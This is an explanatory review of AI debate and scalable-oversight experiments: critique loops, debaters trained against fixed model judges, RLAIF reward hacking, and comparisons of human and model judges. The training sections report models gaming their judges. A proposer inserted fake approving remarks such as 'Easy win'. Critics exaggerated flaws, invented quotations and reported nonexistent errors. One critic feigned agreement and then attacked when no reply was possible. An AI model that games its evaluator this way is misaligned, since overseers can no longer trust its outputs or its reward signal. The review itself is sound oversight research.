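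These results favour stopping early when a loop answers a single question. A designer could get an answer, ask a separate copy of the model to check it once, and give both to the judge. Elasky and colleagues recommend first testing on a small labelled sample whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic writes. If either test fails, more rounds are unlikely to help. Similarly, forcing extra rounds made translations worse in the debate loop built by Liang and colleagues. Extra rounds may still be useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a benefit there with a deliberately weakened judge.

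Letting the critic agree with an answer may matter as much as the number of rounds. In Liang and colleagues' loop, the negative side had to oppose every answer, even the right ones. The critics here could agree, and they wrongly objected to about 1 to 2% of the puzzle answers and 3 to 11% of the programs, which helps to explain why judges seldom rejected right answers.

### Mathematics

Elasky and colleagues initially left out mathematics because models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps. The judge had to label only the final answer, so a critic that exposed a bad step could persuade the judge to reject a correct answer. In June 2026 they added results for olympiad problems, including some from competitions held too recently for the models to have trained on them.

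| Debater and judge | Direct judging | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The first two pairs did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, which makes five successes in eight pairings. But consultancy made all three judges worse than they were alone. The researchers read the transcripts and found that consultants often persuaded weaker judges to accept wrong answers. Only the larger Qwen pair did better with debate than with direct judging. The gpt-oss judge did about as well after a debate as it had with no arguments, so its result counts as a success only because consultancy made it worse.

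### What the five pairings cannot separate

Both conditions held in all three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the original experiment can't show whether each one is necessary. The successful pairings were also the most capable, and a generally better model might write better critiques and check them more often. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge this and call their explanation a hypothesis.

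Mixing the pairs would help to separate the conditions. For example, gpt-oss-20B, which seldom verifies, could judge with critiques from Qwen3.5-122B, a much better critic. If its verdicts improved, verification would be less important than the paper suggests. Pairing critics with judges from other model families would also show how often a critic and judge miss the same errors because they are related.

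The tasks are also a limitation, because anyone can trace a program on *n* = 3 and *s* = 3 and see that it fails. If a critic objects that a housing policy would discourage construction, the judge cannot run a comparable test and may have to decide by how likely the objection sounds. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate can break such questions into smaller claims that a judge can check, but they have not tested this.

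Even code doesn't always come with reliable tests. In the researchers' earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, the judge's false positive rate was 90% with debate and 30% with direct judging. They traced the increase to faulty tasks. One task asked for a value for each day between two dates, inclusive, but its test required one value fewer. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters' programs produced ten values and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. An essay has no tests, so researchers would need another way to establish which verdicts were right before they could measure whether a critic had helped.

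## Training debaters against a fixed judge

The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments gained nothing by misleading the judge. Training on verdicts changes this, because whatever wins earns a reward and becomes more common in later debates. A judge that does well on a sample of ordinary debates can still be a poor source of reward if a model can learn to cause its mistakes.

Suppose a judge accepts any wrong solution that contains a certain reassuring phrase, and an untrained model uses the phrase once in 1,000 solutions. A test of the judge's accuracy would hardly detect the problem. In training, however, wrong solutions with the phrase earn more than wrong solutions without it, so the model uses it more and more often, until the flaw affects most verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, suggests that strong optimisation against any fixed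 source of reward will find its flaws, however intelligent the source is, unless something in the training prevents it. The paper tests whether an opponent could prevent this.

### Debaters trained on stories

In an earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on the QuALITY stories, which the judge couldn't read. Anthropic's researchers had already trained debaters for the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* but, according to Arnesen and colleagues, found no significant gain in judge accuracy.

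The debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers first fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments, partly because the original model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. They then kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters.

The debater learned from pairs of speeches. At each of its two turns it wrote two alternatives, so a single debate branched into four endings. The value of a speech was the judge's average final confidence in the debater's answer across the endings that followed it. Suppose one opening speech leads to endings at 70% and 60%, and the alternative leads to endings at 50% and 40%. The averages are 65% and 45%, and the researchers convert the difference into a target:

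1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (0.65 − 0.45))) = 0.80

Training then moves the model towards preferring the first speech with a probability of 80%. Nothing in this procedure requires the correct answer.

On 433 test questions, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants in a similar way raised the rate at which the judge sided with them from 36% to about 50%, but did not improve the judge's accuracy.

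After training, the debater used 96% more quoted words and the consultant used 70% fewer, though the consultant's change was barely significant. In the trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which neither model had trained against. Win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge. The debaters' arguments worked on both, which suggests that they were better arguments, although both judges are OpenAI models and could share a weakness.

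Rebuttal contributed little. The table gives the judge's average accuracy over the course of training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants in separate transcripts, with the judge's scores averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants in one transcript, neither answering the other | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides, without either answering the other, accounted for seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate. Single-turn debates, which left no room for rebuttal, were also as accurate as two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues think an opponent also helps during training, because unsupported claims and repetition look weak beside a speech with better evidence, so a debater has less to gain from them.

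### A proposer and a critic trained together

In August 2026, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a larger experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model judge supplies the reward. The task was competition mathematics, and the judge could see the whole problem.

1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution with a final answer.
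2. The critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. The experimenters ask it eight times.
4. The proposer's reward, *r*, is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If six verdicts favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.
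5. The training algorithm updates the model from its play in both roles. The judge never changes.

Asking the same judge eight times smooths out random variation but not its consistent errors, which a jury of different judges might reduce.

The debater was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The debater started slightly below that and soon passed it. The team used the correct answers only to measure progress, because nobody would have them on the tasks debate is meant for. The critic is there to make the reward more accurate during training. Afterwards, developers would keep only the proposer's first solution.

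The main comparison was with one-player training, in which the judge reads the solution without a critique. The team also trained a model directly on the correct answers, as an approximate upper limit on performance.

The team tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's decisions to accept or reject answers match their actual correctness. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Like macro-F1, it is low when the judge accepts nearly everything.

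Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge accepts 70 of these and 10 of the wrong ones. The correlation coefficient between acceptance and correctness is 0.58. After the proposer learns to sound convincing, the judge accepts all 75 correct answers and 22 of the 25 wrong ones. The proposer's average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.97, but the coefficient falls to 0.30.

In one-player training, the reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient steadily fell, and the proposer's accuracy rose to a peak and then declined. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

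| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.7263 |
| Judge with a critic | 0.7474 |
| Correct answers | 0.7730 |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 = 0.45

Debate raises peak accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points, and the team considers it more important that accuracy doesn't decline afterward. A developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so one-player training would probably continue past its best point. The team estimates a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

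Slower learning may account for part of the difference. To keep two-player training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. A model that learns more slowly takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. But slower learning doesn't easily explain why accuracy stopped rising about 40% of the way through training and then stayed level. Still, a one-player run at the lower learning rate would show how much of the benefit comes from the critic.

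### What each side learned to write

In one-player training, the proposer began to write comments as if it were the judge or the absent critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. During the same training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one of the problems, a boss delivers nine letters during the day, in numerical order, and puts each on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, we know only that letter 8 has been typed. How many typing orders are possible after lunch?

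Any of letters 1 to 7 may still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible sets. If *k* of these letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9. The secretary may type it in any of *k* + 1 places before, between or after the others, or may have already finished it. The average value of *k* is 3.5, so the total is 128 × (3.5 + 2) = 704.

The trained proposer assumed that letter 9 always came first and answered 128. It then added remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic's name in the prompts) and "Easy win". The judge retraced the argument, repeated the assumption about letter 9 and accepted the answer.

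A critic could expose this kind of error. In another problem, the proposer had to minimize an expression involving three positive numbers that were the roots of a cubic equation. If a cubic has three different real roots, its derivative has two. The proposer relied on the converse, which is false, and gave an answer of about 15.86. The critic pointed out that the cubic has only one real root at the proposer's chosen value, so the expression can't reach that answer. The true minimum is about 15.97. The judge ruled against the proposer despite the plausible calculation.

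Tricks that work on a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the team trained on a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from correct answers improved much more on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller for the model that learned to convince a judge. The team suggests that a judge makes much the same exploitable errors on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect the model's behaviour on many others.

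Two simpler remedies made the problem worse. In one, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. This led to faster hacking because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the other, the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, and its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in ordinary one-player training.

### Which question the judge answers

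The DeepMind judge decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct. Its instructions include ignoring persuasive language but not judging which side argued better. Reasoning itself is a criterion in only one case: the judge should mark wrong any solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it.

This makes the judge's task harder than finding a flaw. A bad step can still lead to the right answer, as in Elasky and colleagues' mathematics problems, so a judge who sees one may have to solve the problem independently to reach a verdict, whereas in the theory of debate one false step is enough to decide the debate. The training also rewards the proposer for reaching correct answers by unsound reasoning, as training on the correct answers would.

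The team expects judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones on subjective questions than in mathematics, because subjective questions have no objective answer to limit what a debater can plausibly claim.

### Why the critic needs a word limit

In the first experiments, critiques had no length limit. They became much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. The team therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding the limit. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning.

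The limits stopped the critic from dominating but did not make it honest. One version of its prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so at first but rarely conceded late in training. A second version told it to give the strongest evidence against every solution, and the critic learned to behave the same way under both prompts. Its reward depended only on how many verdicts went against the proposer, so it got no reward for agreeing.

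Some critiques identified skipped steps and unjustified claims. Others were quibbles about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and these occasionally won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. According to the team's post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, critics also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. When critics had 150 words, they became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate.

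The team compares the ideal critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view a lying critic is acceptable, because only the proposer's solutions matter after training. However, the team doesn't think the observed critics matched this ideal, and it thinks judge hacking is probably the default if nothing restricts the players. A word limit also has a drawback, since a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

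*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also reports an experiment that kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned reasonably well to say whether each solution was right, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely. A critic may therefore be able to recognize a wrong solution and still win more easily by exaggerating than by explaining the error.

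### Better solutions from a misled judge

Wells and colleagues (2026), in work the DeepMind paper discusses as concurrent, also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer's solutions improved, and with the weaker of the two judges tested, they improved more than in one-player training. But the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, whether or not it contained an error, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones.

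In the longer version of the debate, the critic spoke twice, before and after the proposer's rebuttal. It learned to say in its first speech that the solution appeared correct, then to denounce it in its second, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps.

A proposer can learn from a judge that rejects most correct answers, because learning depends on the difference in reward between better and worse solutions to the same problem. If a judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still receive six times as much reward on average. If the critic's attacks lower both rates to 2%, the proposer can no longer learn anything from the verdicts. Something like this may have happened in DeepMind's runs without word limits, where the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed.

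Wells and colleagues reported a single run for each setup and spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for one-player training, so their comparison between the two is tentative. The hacking is better established, because they saw it with both judges and could follow it in the transcripts.

### Comparing the two experiments

| | DeepMind | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debater | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
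| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debater's own model |
| Problems | hard competition problems, many beyond the debater at first | easier competition problems, mostly within the debater's ability |
| Private reasoning | long | at most 768 tokens |
| Length of critique | at most 150 words | at most 768 tokens |
| Last speaker | critic in the main experiment | critic |
| Critic gains when | the judge rejects the solution | the judge rejects the solution |
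| Judge's reliability | stable for much longer than without a critic | fell during training |

Wells and colleagues blame the critic's incentives and the advantage of speaking last. Both probably contribute, since bluffing carries little risk for a critic that is never rewarded for agreeing and never receives a reply. But DeepMind's critic had the same incentive and also spoke last, so these two features can't by themselves explain why the results differ.

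The DeepMind team points instead to the difficulty of the problems. According to its paper, the Qwen model could already solve most of the easier problems, and Wells and colleagues probably shortened its reasoning to leave room for improvement. If nine in ten solutions are correct, a critic can find a real error in only one debate in ten and has to mislead the judge to win any of the others. A critic limited to short reasoning may also miss the real errors.

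Easy problems can't fully explain the difference either, because DeepMind's own critic came to dominate on hard problems when it had no word limit. The limit is therefore the most likely reason. A critic with 768 tokens can write several hundred words, enough for a long and emphatic attack. Hacking also seems to depend on the judge's strength, since Wells and colleagues found it slower and milder with the stronger of their two judges.

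On this reading, the two experiments agree more than their conclusions suggest. An adversarial critic tends to hack the judge in both, and DeepMind found a restriction that limits the hacking on one kind of task. Repeating the Qwen experiment with critiques of at most 100 words would test this reading directly.

### Weaker judges and a chance to reply

DeepMind also weakened its judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem by itself. In one-player training, the model then quickly learned to hack the judge. Adding a critique slowed the decline in the judge's reliability, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. Training with both against the weak judge produced solutions almost as accurate as training with only a critique against the normal judge. The rebuttal did not help the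 normal judge, probably because that judge was already staying reliable without it.

The transcripts are less encouraging than the scores. With the weak judge, critics invented quotations from solutions and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. Proposers replied in capitals and made accusations of their own. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read. Adding the rebuttal also meant that the critic no longer spoke last, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a reply from that of removing the critic's last word. Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides write their final statements simultaneously, so that neither has the advantage of speaking last.

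In another test, the DeepMind team prompted the proposer to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. Early in training it complied, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned its instructions in the solution. It later ignored them, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as usual. Solving the problem correctly was apparently an easier way to win than hiding an error. The team considers this a mild test, because a model can drop an instruction in its prompt more easily than a habit from earlier training.

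Training did not stop a critic instructed to mislead the weak judge from reporting arithmetic errors that did not exist. The judge kept accepting these reports, although the proposer's solutions still improved.

### Selecting instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so Gould and colleagues approximated them in Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026). Like Khan and colleagues, they selected the most persuasive of many versions of each speech instead of changing the model.

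For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged whether each solution was correct, and the researchers used the probability it gave to "yes" as the score.

Suppose the judge gives solution A 0.9 unopposed but 0.2 after the strongest critique, and gives solution B 0.7 unopposed and 0.6 after its strongest critique. Choosing the higher-scoring solution yields A without a critic and B with one. If A scored high because of a flaw that only the critique revealed, the critic has prevented a case of judge hacking.

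The main experiment used 28 questions drawn from programming problems, formal proofs in the language Lean, and visual puzzles. Without a critic, stronger selection raised the proposer's win rate on programming but lowered its accuracy, a sign of judge hacking. On the puzzles, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced the hacking on programming and Lean. Adding a rebuttal brought further gains on programming and the puzzles but lowered accuracy on Lean.

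Arcadia Alignment also gave the unopposed proposer as many extra tokens for thinking as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on programming and the puzzles, but extra thinking helped more on Lean.

One programming problem shows what the selected critiques were like. A tree has *N* arms of length *M*, and a walker starts at the centre and moves to a random neighbour at each step. The program has to calculate how many steps the walker needs, on average, to visit every node. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the single example in the problem:

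*N* × *M* × (*N* × *M* + *N* − 1)

For two arms of length 1, the program's formula gives 2 × 1 × (2 + 2 − 1) = 6. A weak critique also gave the true value as 6, and the judge put the program's chance of being correct at 59%. When a strong critique gave the true value as 4, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

Gould and colleagues present this as a successful counterexample, but the true value is 5. The walker reaches the first end in one step. After that, each attempt to reach the other end takes two steps and succeeds half the time, so it needs four more steps on average. The strong critique correctly claimed that the formula is wrong, but the calculation that persuaded the judge is also wrong. The judge had to answer in one word without reasoning, so it had little opportunity to notice the error.

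### Whether the critic has to improve too

In Gould and colleagues' experiments, selecting the strongest critiques was hardly better than using ordinary ones. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, critics that did not train alongside the proposer gave results similar to or worse than one-player training, and the team concluded that training both together is essential.

Selection may be too weak to show why a critic has to improve. Training can teach a proposer a habit that works across thousands of questions, which choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions can't do. With enough training, a proposer could also learn to write solutions that a fixed critic fails to fault. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit might appear only under stronger optimisation, and that their method is too noisy to detect a small effect.

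A follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment post adds another explanation. Extra critiques can help either by making it possible to pick the strongest one or by allowing the judge's scores to be averaged over all of them. The comment reports a large benefit from averaging and very little from picking the strongest, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. A single critique that seems decisive may be unsound and persuade the judge by luck, whereas an average over many critiques depends less on any one.

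Training both sides does not guarantee that either learns to argue honestly. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on QuALITY under rules based on prover-estimator debate, with a stronger model checking the final claims. The pair settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's recommended strategies and those the models can learn in training. Their models had only 1 billion parameters, and the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability before training, so the experiment is weak evidence about what capable models would learn under the same rules.

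## Human and model judges compared

The experiments on training debaters used model judges because training needs far more verdicts than people can give. The 2018 proposal also left most of the judging to a model, but that model was to be trained on human verdicts. A model without that training can replace a human judge only if it responds to debates similarly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro and colleagues had people and models judge debates about the same claims, and the results only partly support the title.

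### The claims

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten technical topics, such as nuclear fusion, black holes and supersonic aircraft. In each pair, one statement is true and the other is false. Each topic also has a pair of general statements. For supersonic aircraft, the true one is that people have built aircraft that can reach the speed of sound, and the false one is that nobody has done so reliably. One specific pair is about US policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable.

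Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds. Each had to stay consistent with the general statement on its side, so that they couldn't drift towards the same position in different words. In the supersonic debate, one side cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The other, writing its opening argument at the same time, claimed that no such aircraft flew reliably and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The inference is reasonable but the premise is false, and a judge who knows nothing about Concorde has only the debaters' conflicting claims to go on.

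The study had 507 human participants and collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models. No outside experts checked the statements, and some are debatable. For example, one of the general statements labeled "true" is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

### Measuring beliefs in people and inducing them in models

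Participants first chose between the two general statements. Carro and colleagues call those who chose correctly "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and aimed for similar numbers of each. Participants then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading a debate, they answered the specific question again.

Most of the models could already answer the questions correctly, so the researchers had to create mistaken model judges. They told each model in its standing instructions that it held either the true or the false general belief and should respond "authentically" from that perspective. With three small open models, they also tried demographic personas and persona capping, a technique that keeps a model's internal activations close to those of a chosen character. In other runs, they assigned no belief.

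Instructed models' first answers to the specific questions matched their general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people.

### Room for improvement

The table compares people with the five commercial models when nobody had told the models what to believe. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
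|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

Only the gains for people (p = 0.028) and GPT-5.2 (p = 0.044) were statistically significant, while Claude Sonnet 4's drop was not (p = 0.068).

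Debates raised people's accuracy by 16 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by less than 6, but GPT-5.2 could not have gained more than 15 because at most 15% of its initial answers were wrong. It corrected 43% of its wrong answers and changed 1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 35% and 11% for people. By this measure, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash used the debates at least as well as people did. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse, at 18% and 10%. The models started with few wrong answers, so their correction rates are imprecise.

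The small open models were less accurate with a debate than without one. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a statistically significant drop. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B each fell by about 10 points or more, but those drops were not significant. Position bias explains much of Gemma's loss. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama scored 83.3% with the true side first, which was better than its score without a debate, and 42.4% with the true side second.

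Before the debate, people scored below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so guessing afterward would have raised their accuracy by almost 9 points. Their final score of 57.6% is also not significantly better than guessing (p is about 0.18). But they kept 34 of their 38 initially correct answers, whereas they would have kept only about half by guessing.

Two other groups of participants read the same kind of debate before joining a discussion. Including their answers from before the discussion brings the sample to 324 people. The whole sample's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% after reading the debate. Participants corrected 58 wrong answers and changed 25 right answers to wrong ones. The larger sample is stronger evidence that debate helps people, though the gain is about 10 points instead of 16.

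Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The facts about Concorde were new to some participants but were probably in a large model's training data. Their suggestion would also explain why model judges gained so much from debates about stories they couldn't read. The contrast between people and models may therefore be due less to how well they assess arguments than to the information they already had.

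### Opposite movements behind an average

For models told what to believe, average accuracy often barely changed because grounded and erroneous judges moved in opposite directions.

| Judge and format | Told the true belief | Told the false belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, debate | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
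| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 92.0% → 75.0% | 11.0% → 21.0% | 51.5% → 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% |

Debate raised GPT-5.2's average accuracy by one point. It made the model nearly perfect when it started from the true belief, but less accurate when it started from the false one. A debate transcript contains arguments for both sides, so a judge can find support in it for whichever belief it started with. A consultant supports only one side, and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to move towards the consultant's answer whichever belief it started from. Debate improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from both starting points, so the polarisation isn't inevitable.

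These models probably didn't hold false beliefs in the way people do. The judge's prompt told them to base the verdict only on the assigned belief and the arguments, not on general knowledge. A model told that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft was therefore not allowed to use general knowledge about Concorde. The prompt also allowed the judge to revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may have treated these instructions as conflicting, so a model that kept the false belief may only have been following the prompt.

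The models' stated confidence fits this explanation. In panels of judges, the models were about 10 points more confident when their answer agreed with the assigned belief, but only 3.5 points more confident when it was correct. People who were highly confident after a debate were more likely to be right. In a pooled sample, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole sample.

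### Debate compared with consultancy

A separate group of 80 people questioned a lone consultant, and their accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Their average confidence still rose by 16 points, more than the 10-point rise after debate.

A significant gain after debate and no gain after consultancy don't by themselves show that debate is better. Carro and colleagues don't report a direct test of the difference between the two for human judges. The final accuracies differ by 8.9 points, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −6 to 24, so the difference isn't significant. The consultancy group also started with a higher share of grounded judges, 60% compared with 51%. Comparing the changes instead (a gain of 16.3 points after debate and a loss of 2.5 after consultancy) gives a p-value of about 0.03 before correction for multiple comparisons.

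The two formats differ more clearly in which answers people changed. After consultancy, people were about as likely to abandon a right answer (44%) as to correct a wrong one (41%). After debate, they abandoned 11% of their right answers and corrected 35% of their wrong ones.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that judged both debate and consultancy. With no assigned belief, it scored 78.9% after debate and 76.6% after consultancy, which is not a significant difference.

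A study of claims on which judges had firm opinions provides stronger direct evidence. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. In both formats, GPT-4o argued using reference sources and judges could ask questions. Each format had 448 sessions.

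| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Final accuracy was significantly higher with debate than with consultancy overall and for mainstream judges, but not for sceptics. About half of the 15-point advantage for mainstream judges comes from consultancy lowering their accuracy. When they started with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer in only 39.5% of sessions. The test for whether debate's advantage depended on prior belief was not significant (p = 0.13), so the difference between the two groups may be due to chance.

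Rahman and colleagues found little difference between human and model judges. After debate, people scored 70.1%, GPT-4o with no assigned belief scored 69.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.7%. Qwen scored 19 points higher with debate than with consultancy. This suggests that a small model can benefit from hearing an opponent when both sides can cite sources, though Qwen might have scored at least as well alone.

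When GPT-4o received the human participants' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs, its accuracy rose to 78.5%. Beliefs had the opposite effect in the 2026 study, where the commercial models averaged only 50% to 61% after debate when told what to believe, and some of the small open models scored lower. Carro and colleagues think the difference may come from how strongly the assigned belief overrode the model's existing knowledge. Telling a model to play a 60-year-old who doubts vaccines constrains it less than telling it that a specific fact is false.

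The evidence from climate claims is more limited. The abstract of the conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* covers both subjects, but only models judged the climate claims in the June 2025 version.

### Panels of people

Combining several judges might correct individual errors. In the 2026 study, Carro and colleagues formed 72 panels of three afterwards from people who had read the same debate. The panel members never met, and each panel's majority answer counted as its verdict. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when each vote was weighted by the person's confidence. Both gains were significant. Weighting made two more panels correct before the debate and two more after it, so it didn't add to the gain.

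Voting makes a debate's effect look larger because it moves accuracy further from 50%, and it helps only if judges are already right more often than wrong. The 324 people who read debates were right 58.6% of the time afterwards. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 62.8% of the time, almost exactly what the panels scored. Before the debate, people were right 48.5% of the time, and a majority of three would be right 47.8% of the time.

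Group discussion did not improve people's accuracy. After reading a debate and answering, 127 of the 324 people talked in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### Panels of models

Most of the model panels consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In half of them, the majority had been told the true general belief, and in the other half, the false one. The accuracy of majority voting rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it with three judges, and from 52.5% to 56.3% with seven. Neither gain was significant, nor was the difference between panel sizes.

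This result depends heavily on the experiment's design. After the debate, three-judge panels were right 95.5% of the time if most members had been told the truth and 12.1% of the time if most had been told the falsehood, which averages to 53.8%. A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share, and in half of the panels the researchers had told most members the same falsehood. Larger panels might still help with errors that models make on their own.

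Requiring three judges to reach a consensus significantly lowered accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0%, a difference of 19 out of 386 panels. However, the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong, and there were roughly 16 of these (about 4%). Some would have been wrong anyway, but this scoring could account for much of the fall.

The discussions do show strong pressure to conform. In panels of three copies of the same model, when the judges didn't have to agree, those in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time and those in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) reports a similar problem in group discussions, where models often switched from correct answers to incorrect ones. Accuracy could fall even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

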